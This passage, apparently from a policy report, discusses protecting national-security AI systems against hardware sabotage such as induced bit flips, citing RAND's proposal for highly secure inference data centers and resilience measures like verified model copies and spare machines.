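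AI systems used in national security and emergency response can have much stronger protection than a rented GPU. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running them in special facilities with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. An attacker would have no ordinary way to run a hammering program on fixed software, and restricted access would stop most attackers from reaching the hardware with a coil or a laser. RAND says operators could build these facilities with existing technology, but that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most uses.

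Resilience helps even when prevention fails. Mazarr proposes it as an alternative to threatening sabotage, as does *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Resilience against bit flips would mean keeping verified copies of the model, spare machines in other places and a way to work without AI for a while. An enemy who expected the model to be back within minutes would gain much less from ruining it.
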